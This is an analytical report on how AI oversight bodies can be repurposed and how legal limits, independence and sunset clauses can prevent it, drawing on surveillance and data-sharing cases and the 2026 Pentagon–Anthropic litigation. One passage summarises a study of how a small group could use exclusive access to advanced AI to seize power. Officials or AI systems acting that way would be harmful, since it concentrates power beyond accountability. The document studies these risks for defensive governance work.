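# Designing AI oversight institutions to resist repurposing and mission creep

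## What AI overseers hold and how it comes to serve other ends

AI oversight institutions are bodies that check how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Most are young. The United Kingdom set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and the European Union has applied its AI Act, a general law on AI, in stages since 2025. In the United States, the much older Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that contain AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six such arrangements, including the voluntary commitments of the leading AI laboratories, because these are what operate in practice for the most capable systems.

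An AI overseer needs information, access to models or sites, and powers to permit, block or punish, which together make up its oversight capacity. Nothing restricts this capacity to safety purposes. A list of who owns the largest AI computing clusters helps an inspector decide where to look, but it would be just as useful to a finance ministry, a spy agency or a rival company.

Mission creep is the gradual growth of an institution's tasks beyond those its founders gave it. Repurposing is the deliberate use of oversight capacity for a purpose other than the one that justified it. The controller is whoever can in practice direct the oversight body, now or later. This may be a minister, a president or sometimes a company's board.

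### An inventory of oversight capacity

Six kinds of capacity recur in AI law and in proposals for it. The uses in the right-hand column are possibilities, not events.

| Capacity | Legitimate use | Plausible other use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and training declarations: how much computing power (compute) a developer has and what it trains | Finding the developers whose models need testing | Telling a favoured company what its rivals are building |
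| Customer identity records: who rents compute from cloud providers | Tracing the maker of a dangerous model | Watching journalists or activists who rent compute |
| Access to unreleased models | Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Running the model for hacking or political strategy while few others have it |
| Incident reports | Warning other developers of a fault | Attacking systems whose makers have not yet repaired the fault |
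| Licences and release reviews | Holding back an unsafe model | Holding back a model until its maker changes its answers about the government |
| Chip-level controls: hardware functions that report on a chip or restrict it | Detecting smuggled chips | Switching off a political opponent's data centre |

Declaration requirements usually depend on a threshold measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under the AI Act a developer must notify the European Commission once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP. The FDA is a mature example of an agency that handles incident reports and licences. Rost writes that it had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by early 2025. It keeps a database of adverse events and can issue recalls or withdraw an authorisation.

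An overseer's data is much easier to divert than powers such as licensing, because someone can copy a database without removing the original, and the firm that supplied the data may never find out. A firm that is refused a licence knows at once, though perhaps not the true reason.

Access to AI models becomes more valuable as the models become more capable. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, warns that senior officials could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems on security grounds, then use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain more power. It also recommends that developers share their models' capabilities, and information about them, with several independent parties so that no small group has them alone. An overseer with model access is therefore a protection if it is one of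 several such parties, but a danger if whoever controls it is the only party outside the company with access.

Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit for the standard of non-domination, under which nobody may hold an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, even if no one misuses it. The test is whether those affected can challenge, review and override decisions. Rost found the six arrangements more consistently weak on this standard and on legitimacy than on the ability to correct AI systems or withstand shocks. The ratings are one analyst's, and Rost offers them as hypotheses.

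### Who changes the use

An overseer's capacity can come to serve other ends in three ways: the overseer expands its own tasks, its controller redirects it, or an outsider gets hold of that capacity.

Most people who worry about bureaucracies worry that they will expand from within. In William Niskanen's 1971 theory, officials pursue some mix of salary, reputation and power, and a larger budget helps them get all three. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011), a survey of the field, describes the later evidence as mixed. Agencies sometimes refuse work, since a new task may bring controversy or a quarrel with another agency. The FDA insisted for years that it had no authority over tobacco before it claimed that authority, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued before the Supreme Court that it could not regulate greenhouse gases. An AI testing institute might well avoid police work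 too, because taking it on could make the companies it tests less cooperative.

Whoever controls a system can use it for something other than its original purpose. Moscow introduced Sfera, a system that lets metro passengers pay by facial recognition, as a convenience for riders. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) collects reports that by 2022 the authorities had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Past protesters also reported arrests ahead of large holidays, before any new protest had begun.

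Outsiders may be able to get what an oversight body holds without the consent of the body or whoever controls it. A court can order an agency to hand over records, a thief can copy them, and a new regime takes over databases, powers and staff together. Sania and colleagues describe a milder version in the United States, where Flock Safety sells licence-plate cameras to businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens. The customers own the data, but federal agencies have gained access to such data through informal arrangements that get around state laws. One press report they cite describes a Texas police officer who searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion.

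### Why nobody notices in time

Small steps are hard to oppose one by one. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change in a data system's proper work that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The system ends up doing a different kind of thing without anyone having debated the change. Mission creep, which concerns an institution's tasks rather than a data system, often accompanies function creep, as when an institution takes on a task because its database already makes it easy.

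Innovation also changes what systems do, but the abstract reprinted by The Living Library distinguishes function creep by some qualitative change. Koops also examines how people use the term in debate. Someone who calls a change function creep claims that what looked like more of the same was really a break, and asks for the discussion that should have happened first.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects to treating mission creep as an exception. It argues that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so anyone who builds one should expect it to be repurposed. That seems right for databases and general-purpose models, which have no fixed function. It is less convincing for a licensing power, because a statute can at least list what officials may consider.

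### The routes

Most ways of putting an overseer to a new use don't require a vote in the legislature. Amending the law is slow and public, but some laws contain a shortcut. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's compute threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can therefore change how many firms must declare without proposing a new law. American presidents who cannot persuade Congress to build the agency they want often act alone (Howell and Lewis 2002), and a later executive order can redirect an agency set up by an earlier one.

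Reinterpretation can change what a law permits without changing its text. The FDA tried this when it claimed authority over tobacco under its existing statute, a reading the Supreme Court rejected in 2000. Lawmakers sometimes leave room for reinterpretation on purpose. *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* (Jorgensen and Shepsle 1994) describes a coalition in which one faction insists on provision A and the other on an incompatible provision B. If they cannot compromise, they may enact both or say nothing on the issue, and risk leaving the outcome to whoever interprets the law later. If an AI law stated in one place that declarations serve public safety and in another that they serve national security, a new controller could find a plausible reading to justify almost any use of them.

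Stix (2021) observes in *Foundations for the future* that governments turn to existing institutions in an emergency because that is quicker than building new ones. An up-to-date register of compute would be an obvious tool to use after a large cyberattack. Stix adds that institutions are difficult to change once they exist. This helps a good limit last, but it may also keep an emergency use going after the emergency.

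New staff can change how an overseer uses what it holds, even if the rules stay the same. Gersen cites studies in which agencies' output shifted after their personnel changed. In 2025, a new administration gave the US government's AI testing centre a new name and new priorities without new legislation.

Data-sharing agreements are probably the least visible route. Sfera draws on passport databases and on records from public services and local administration. Gersen explains that under American law an agency must generally consult the public before it issues a binding rule, but it can often choose whether to act through one. An agreement between two offices to exchange company records may need no public consultation.

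### Agencies that drift from their founders

Political scientists have long studied a similar problem, which is how the people who create an agency can hold it to what they agreed. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that administrative procedures are a large part of the solution, because they steer an agency without requiring politicians to watch it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, their 1989 sequel, explains why correction after the event often fails.

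The argument can be put on a single line, with invented numbers. Let 0 stand for using compute declarations only in safety tests, and 10 for using them for any purpose of state. The House of Representatives would like 2, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and they agree on a law at 5. The agency then moves to 7. Both chambers want to go back, but 7 is closer to the president's 8 than 5 is, so the president vetoes their bill. (The model leaves out the possibility that Congress overrides the veto.)

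If the agency moves to 10, which is too far for all three, a correction will pass this time. But the president will sign only a bill at 6 or higher, because anything lower is farther from 8 than 10 is. The bargain at 5 is not restored in either case.

So a new use is safe from reversal as long as one party with a veto prefers it to the original deal. McCubbins and colleagues note that the president is in the stronger position, because a president can dismiss agency heads and issue orders without the agreement of either chamber. Their historical example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which courts read as also protecting air that was already clean. The coalition behind the law had arguably not expected this. Congress could not restore the earlier policy, and in 1977 it changed the EPA's procedures to guard against further surprises.

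Their remedy is to bind the agency beforehand. The law can spell out exactly what the agency may do. Where that is impossible, it can require the agency to announce a change, hear objections and justify itself on a written record, so that opponents have time to act before the change becomes established. The law can also give the groups it is meant to favour a place in the procedure, so that they can raise what McCubbins and colleagues call a fire alarm. The agency then runs without constant direction, changing its policies only as those groups change their minds.

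Procedures meant to keep an AI overseer on autopilot might lead it to follow large developers, who would be the best equipped to use them. Gersen reports a 1998 study of a reform of doctors' fees in which the responsible agency listened more to physicians who expected to lose income than to those the reform was meant to benefit. Gersen concludes that procedures matter, but perhaps not in the predictable way the theory requires.

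### Founders who lose power

All of this assumes that the danger comes from agency drift, in which officials depart from the founders' bargain. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, in a 1989 commentary in the same volume of the *Virginia Law Review*, pointed to a second danger, coalition drift (Gersen calls it legislative drift). Elections may replace the founders with people who want something else.

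Terry Moe's essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, also from 1989, starts with designers who know they may lose office. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on the essay, such designers write rigid mandates, rely on professionals who will defend their own autonomy, keep political appointees few and resist formal powers of political oversight. Their opponents usually help with the drafting too, and ask for structures that let politicians influence the agency and procedures that slow it down. Moe concludes that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective".

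Protection against one kind of drift can therefore make the other worse. If the founders of an AI agency fear that it will run out of control, they can let the minister dismiss its head at will, approve its investigations, set its budget and read its files. This makes agency drift less likely, but the next minister inherits all of those powers. If the founders fear the next minister more, they can give the head a fixed term and close the files to politicians, but this leaves fewer ways to stop the agency from widening its own tasks.

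Lawmakers seem to anticipate that a later coalition may control the agencies they create. Gersen cites research on American states in which legislators who faced greater political uncertainty made more use of insulated boards. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath 2019) examines the problem in Congress. In theory, Congress should delegate most when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because it then has less reason to fear what the president will do with the agency. But unified control always ends, and the agency's broad powers may then serve a different coalition. The paper's proposed answer involves statutory deadlines, which push the agency to write its rules promptly. The founders of an AI agency could set a deadline for rules on what it may do with its data, so that those rules are settled while the founders are still in office.

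Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that moderately insulating an agency from politicians serves majorities better than full political control. An elected politician's position almost always differs from the majority's in one direction or the other, and a fully controlled agency shifts with each politician. How much insulation is moderate remains a matter of judgement. For an AI overseer, the risk that a new controller will repurpose the agency arguably deserves more weight than the risk that the agency will expand its own mission. Gradual expansion gives critics time to respond, whereas a controller with the right powers can redirect the agency in days. The argument is weaker where the agency has sole access to a dangerous model, since its own staff could then do harm just as quickly.

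### Six AI systems in democracies and autocracies

Democracies also have to worry about this. Sania and colleagues expected the features of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices to vary with the type of regime. To test this, they traced six systems through ten stages, from first idea and procurement to testing, oversight and current state. They drew on audits, procurement notices, leaked material, official statements and investigative reporting.

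| System | Where | Purpose | A feature that enabled abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates | Searchers log reasons too vague to audit |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Police have wide discretion and follow inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests, wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
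| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifying military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a check |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | Officials combine medical, utility and location data and target Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payment | Limits on biometric data exempt police and intelligence agencies |

Contrary to expectation, features that enable abuse appeared in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. Sania and colleagues group them as overreliance on automation, large-scale merging of data, repurposing of administrative and military systems, gaps in law and oversight, users who ignore the rules, and harm to protected groups. Few of these depend on a powerful model. In Xinjiang, police reportedly used simple rules rather than machine learning to decide whom to detain.

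Few people can veto a new use of a centralised system such as Sfera. But control also failed in the Flock network, which has thousands of owners, because nobody was clearly responsible for it. Spreading a capacity among many holders evidently does not protect against new uses if each holder can use it alone.

Only SlimmeCheck ended in a formal shutdown. Amsterdam had run a pilot with outside evaluators, and officials could point to data showing that the system did worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues conclude from this that governments should set the criteria for failure before a pilot starts.

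Six cases cannot show how often repurposing happens. The researchers chose surveillance, policing and information-control systems with enough public documentation in English. They looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it to later work. None of the six is an AI oversight body. The comparison is better evidence for how safeguards fail than for how likely an AI overseer is to be repurposed.

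### Four questions for any safeguard

One person may be able to set aside a rule that looks strict on paper just by signing an order, so a safeguard should be tested by asking whether the person with the most reason to remove it could do so. Four questions cover most of this test.

1. Who can remove it? Forethought separates protections that a leader can drop alone from those, such as outside government oversight of an AI company, that need someone else's consent. The question covers anyone who can ignore a safeguard as well as anyone who can repeal it.
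2. How fast? A limit that takes a year to change gives courts, legislators and the press time to react. One that an official can lift overnight gives them none.
3. How visibly? A public amendment warns people before the use changes. A private agreement to share data may come to light years later, or never.
4. What happened when someone tried? A safeguard that has survived a determined attempt has better evidence behind it than one that nobody has yet had reason to attack.

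The Flock system requires police to log why they are looking up a vehicle. Any officer can defeat this safeguard by typing a vague reason, which takes seconds and doesn't stand out from other entries. Investigators who examined the logs found so many vague reasons that the audits had become ineffective.

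## Legal limits on purpose

A legislature can try to prevent repurposing with a one-sentence purpose limitation, a rule that forbids an institution from using data or powers for any purpose other than the one for which it obtained them. Such a rule costs little, needs no special technology and gives the people affected something to rely on in court. But another law can change the rule or let officials bypass it. In most of the cases below, officials used a second law, or an exception in the original one, to reach the same data or the same company without openly defying the rule.

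### Compatible use and exclusive use

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and allows them to use the data for other purposes only if these are compatible with the original ones. Article 6(4) lists what an organisation must weigh when judging compatibility: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

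Suppose an AI regulator holds the phone numbers of a laboratory's safety staff so that it can reach them in an emergency. Calling them about an emergency drill would probably be compatible with that purpose. Giving their numbers to an immigration office would fail almost every criterion for compatibility.

The test does not apply if the person consents, or if EU or national law authorises the new use as a necessary and proportionate measure for certain aims, including national security, defence and the prosecution of crime. A parliament can therefore permit a use that an official could not justify without such a law.

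Independent data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They can order an organisation to stop processing personal data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. Individuals can also go to court and claim compensation. The main gap for an AI overseer is that the GDPR protects only information about people. It would cover a record of a journalist renting computing power, but not a company's declaration of how much computing power it used to train a model.

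An exclusive-use statute leaves less to judgement, because it names the one permitted use and forbids the rest. For example, the American census law, Title 13, section 9 of the US Code, forbids officials from using census answers for anything but statistics and from publishing them in a form that identifies anyone. An official who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is part of the same executive branch that may have wanted the data.

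### Census answers and tax returns

American law already protected the confidentiality of census answers when the United States entered the Second World War. In early 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army tables showing where Japanese Americans lived, in some cities block by block. The tables named nobody, so the Bureau could say it had kept its promise of confidentiality. The army used them to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast.

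In March 1942 Congress went further with the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give individual census records to other agencies for use in the war, regardless of earlier laws. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found that in August 1943 the Treasury, which then included the Secret Service, asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau supplied 79 names within about a week.

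The suspension of confidentiality ended in 1947, but Seltzer and Anderson did not publish the evidence of the disclosure until 2007. The Bureau had long maintained that it never released information about individuals. A court case could hardly have helped the 79 people, because they had no way of knowing about the disclosure and the 1942 act had made it lawful.

Until the 1970s a president could open tax returns to other agencies by executive order. After Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax information against political enemies, Congress rewrote the law in 1976. Section 6103 of the tax code now makes returns confidential unless a listed exception applies. Officials who break the rule face up to five years in prison, and taxpayers can sue for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure.

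One of the many exceptions lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give certain information to an agency investigating crimes unrelated to tax, if the agency gives the taxpayer's name and address and the reason for its request. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security relied on this exception in an agreement to share information on immigrants. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the IRS supplied about 47,000.

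Courts have disagreed about the data sharing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, upheld that refusal in February 2026. But in November 2025 another judge in the same district, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the sharing policy because the IRS had not followed the statute's conditions. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses it already held. Later that month Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by giving ICE addresses when ICE's request had not included a proper one.

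The exception could justify disclosures of this kind, but most of these disclosures were unlawful because they did not meet its paperwork requirements. Because the conditions were detailed, the judges could check compliance without deciding whether immigration enforcement was a good use of tax records. But the first order to suspend the policy came more than three months after the data was transferred. ICE could have copied or acted on an address in that time, and a court order cannot erase what agency staff have already learned.

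### Lorry tolls and contact tracing

Germany's motorway toll for lorries, which began in 2005, relies on onboard devices and roadside cameras that record where vehicles travel. The toll law originally allowed the operator to use the data only for the purposes of that law. In 2003, a local court in Gummersbach nevertheless held that investigators could obtain such data under ordinary criminal procedure. Parliament responded in 2004 by amending the law so that nobody could transfer, use or seize the data under any other legislation.

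Because of the addition, a regional court in Magdeburg refused in 2006 to let prosecutors have toll records. Two interior ministers proposed loosening the ban to give police access, Wolfgang Schäuble in 2005 and Hans-Peter Friedrich during coalition talks in 2013. Both proposals met strong opposition and failed.

The ban on police use of toll data hampered the search for a lorry driver who fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways between 2008 and 2013. The federal police set up their own number-plate readers along the roads instead, and eventually caught him. The law did not stop the state from building another database, but the police had to collect new data for a particular investigation, which is slower and easier to limit than searching the past journeys of every lorry in the country.

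In March 2020 Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, and later added a wearable token. Ministers promised to use the data only to trace contacts of people with COVID-19, but at first no statute imposed that limit. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents were using the system, a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. The police had already done so in a murder investigation.

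The power had existed all along. The minister responsible for TraceTogether, Vivian Balakrishnan, said he had not had the code in mind when he made the promise. After public anger, parliament passed a law within a month that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, with up to two years in prison for misuse. That was a real limit, though a looser one than people had been promised when they joined. (Decentralised contact-tracing systems, which leave the records on users' phones, avoid much of this problem.)

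If prosecutors, tax inspectors or intelligence agencies could still demand declarations under their own laws, an AI regulator's assurance that it will use them "only for safety" would give about as little protection as the TraceTogether promise did. The German wording is better because it deals with those other laws directly. A later parliament can repeal it, as Congress overrode census secrecy in 1942, but has to do so in public.

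### The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic

Governments can also repurpose a power to block companies. In 2026 the US Department of Defense used two supply-chain security laws against Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon is not an AI safety regulator, but an AI overseer might well hold a power to exclude suppliers. The case shows how far a statute's wording can bind a minister who is determined to use that power.

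Judge Rita Lin describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of Claude in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

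On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what the military needs. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

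The formal designations came on 3 March, under two statutes that look alike.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Main safeguards | Consultation, a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | A similar written finding, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay if the matter is urgent |
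| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome by autumn 2026 | Blocked in March, struck down in August | Never suspended by the D.C. Circuit, upheld in September |

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits, both filed on 9 March. On 26 March, the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, although Judge Lin delayed its effect for seven days. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to move to other suppliers by lawful means.

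Hours later the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, posted that the designation remained "in full force and effect" under section 4713. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who said that some lawyers thought the injunction did not affect the second designation. On their view, the injunction left Anthropic in much the same practical position as before.

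On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), did not decide whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they saw this as mainly a financial loss to one company, and thought judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a conflict would be worse.

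#### The August judgment

In a final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing before imposing the penalty. Lin also found that the section 3252 designation violated the statute, writing that section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks" and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

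Procedural safeguards also mattered. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished the four-page assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Neither the file nor the letters to Congress discussed any milder measure. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "we are very close here."

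The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first said that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

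Lin's judgment covered the Pentagon and eight other agencies that had cut Anthropic off, so the president's order lost much of its legal effect. Lin rejected the separate claim that the president had exceeded the powers of the office.

#### The September ruling

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users, and a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential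 contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it a fair chance to reply.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read the word as skilful operation or control, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon found unreasonable would count as a threat.

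Section 4713 uses the phrase "any person", so the majority's reading has some basis in the text. But the word "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which makes Henderson's reading at least as natural. If the majority's reading stands, it will repurpose a law against tampering by also giving the Pentagon leverage in ordinary contract disputes.

#### The government's case

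The government had a serious argument. Elected leaders and their appointees, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A commander could reasonably prefer a model whose maker does not object to the mission.

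That is a good reason to buy from someone else. Lin did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so, and neither did Anthropic, as its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states. The argument gives much less support to a ban on business unrelated to the military. It also applies to every supplier of an opaque model, as Lin pointed out, so it cannot explain why only Anthropic received the label.

#### What the courts protected, and when

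The California court protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government, its right to a hearing before punishment, and its business with civilian agencies and with contractors on non-military work. But agencies had begun to cut the company off within hours of the president's post, while the injunction came 27 days after the post and the final judgment six months after the post. In the meantime, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had moved a contract to a competitor.

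The military exclusion remained in effect. By June, Michael said, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, and MeriTalk, a technology news site, reported a 29 September deadline for removing Anthropic's software. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without section 4713, but the section also gave it the power to keep Anthropic out of other companies' work for the Pentagon, under an official finding that Anthropic endangered national security.

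On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

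To guard against this, the drafters of an AI oversight law could define the threat by who causes it and how, so that a disagreement over contract terms doesn't qualify. They could also apply the same definition to every law that allows the government to exclude an AI developer, because a narrow definition in one statute gives little protection if a minister can cite a broader one in another.

### Powers that expire

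An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, requires supporters of a new use to pass a law to keep it, rather than requiring opponents to pass one to stop it.

In the earlier example of agency drift, the House wanted 2, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and the president's veto protected an agency that had moved to 7. Now suppose that every use beyond safety tests lapses after five years, so that the agency goes back to 0 if nobody acts. The president can no longer protect those uses with a veto and needs a new bill, but the House will accept nothing above 4, because 4 is as far from its preferred 2 as 0 is.

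In practice, legislatures can keep extending an expiry date. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Messages to and from Americans are also collected, and the FBI can search them. Congress created the power in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It also passed short extensions in December 2017 and December 2023, when it ran out of time to pass a longer renewal.

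Congress renewed the power each time, but the deadlines gave critics a chance to restrict it. In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Reformers, who could cite published counts of FBI searches, did win a ban on most searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crime. They also got a renewal of two years instead of five, which brought the power back before Congress in 2026, under a different president. But the 2024 law also widened the range of companies that must assist, so a deadline can help people expand a power as well as restrict it.

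Collection can also continue after the statute lapses, because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time and an existing approval remains in force. In 2024 the government obtained a new approval shortly before the deadline, which would have carried the programme into 2025 even if Congress had not renewed the statute.

Some powers do lapse. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the government once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, expired in March 2020 when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a renewal. Section 702 may have survived because the agencies needed it more. Intelligence officials describe it as one of their most valuable tools, and few legislators want to be blamed if an attack follows its expiry.

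An AI overseer's core mandate would be safer if it were permanent and only exceptions to it expired, such as permission to share declarations with the police during an emergency. If the whole mandate had an expiry date, a company that dislikes safety testing could end it just by blocking the renewal.

### When the wall blocks useful sharing

Purpose limits can also keep information from people who need it. Critics usually point to "the wall" between American intelligence agents and criminal investigators before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Foreign intelligence wiretaps were easier to obtain than criminal ones, but courts had allowed the government to use them only if intelligence was the main purpose. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures to keep prosecutors from directing such surveillance, and officials applied them more and more broadly in the years that followed.

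In late August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would help to hijack one of the planes on September 11. A criminal investigator at the FBI in New York, who was working on the bombing of the warship USS Cole, asked to join the search. FBI headquarters refused because of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations, and the agent replied in an angry email that someday somebody would die.

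The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that the rules had not required the refusal. The criminal investigators could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case, and the National Security Agency had already cleared the relevant information for them. Almost everyone involved had misunderstood what the rules allowed. A special appeals court had also ruled in 2002 that the surveillance law never required the wall.

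The objection still has force, because officials who face punishment for sharing too much, and none for sharing too little, will tend to refuse to share when they are unsure. The PATRIOT Act of October 2001 dealt with this by weakening the purpose test, so that foreign intelligence only had to be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. That made sharing easier, but it also let prosecutors rely much more on a power that Congress had created for spying.

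A narrower remedy is to specify in law when sharing is allowed. An AI law could let inspectors warn the police about an imminent threat to life, for instance, and specify which officials may pass on the warning, what it may contain and who must be told afterwards. An inspector who finds that a customer is using a model to design a pathogen would then know to give the police that customer's details, but not the whole register.

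### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act limits what regulators may do with developers' information. It binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must keep what they learn confidential to protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections, national security, and criminal and administrative proceedings. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers under the Act. They must also protect this data against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties also cover the documents that developers of general-purpose models submit.

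Authorities can still share information with one another and issue warnings. They can pass confidential material to regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. Article 78 also preserves any duty under a member state's criminal law to provide information. A prosecutor with a valid national order might therefore obtain a developer's file from an AI regulator, much as the Singapore police obtained TraceTogether data.

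Article 78 is mainly a rule about secrecy. It restricts what authorities may ask for and whom they may tell, but it does not plainly limit their use of the information to enforcing the Act. An official who used a developer's confidential plans to advise a minister on industrial policy might have to argue about necessity and deletion, but would not be violating an outright ban. EU competition law is stricter. Under Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, officials may use information from an antitrust investigation only for the purpose for which they acquired it, subject to listed exceptions. An amendment to the AI Act could add the same rule, but to match the German toll law, the amendment would also have to bar seizure under other legislation.

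## Independent boards, inspectors and auditors

A limit on an institution's purpose needs an enforcer who does not answer to the official who wants to break it. Legislatures usually give this job to a board of several members, an inspector inside the agency or an outside auditor. Each depends on independence, which consists of several separate protections, and whoever controls the institution can disable the overseer by defeating only one or two of them.

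### The parts of independence

| Protection | What it is for | How a controller can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by several parties | Keeping loyalists out | Leave the post empty, or name an acting head |
| Fixed term | Letting the head outlast a government | Press the head to resign |
| Removal only for cause | Protecting a head who reports bad news | Dismiss the head anyway and argue about it in court |
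| Own budget | Freedom from financial pressure | Withhold the money |
| Own staff | Investigating without borrowed people | Freeze hiring |
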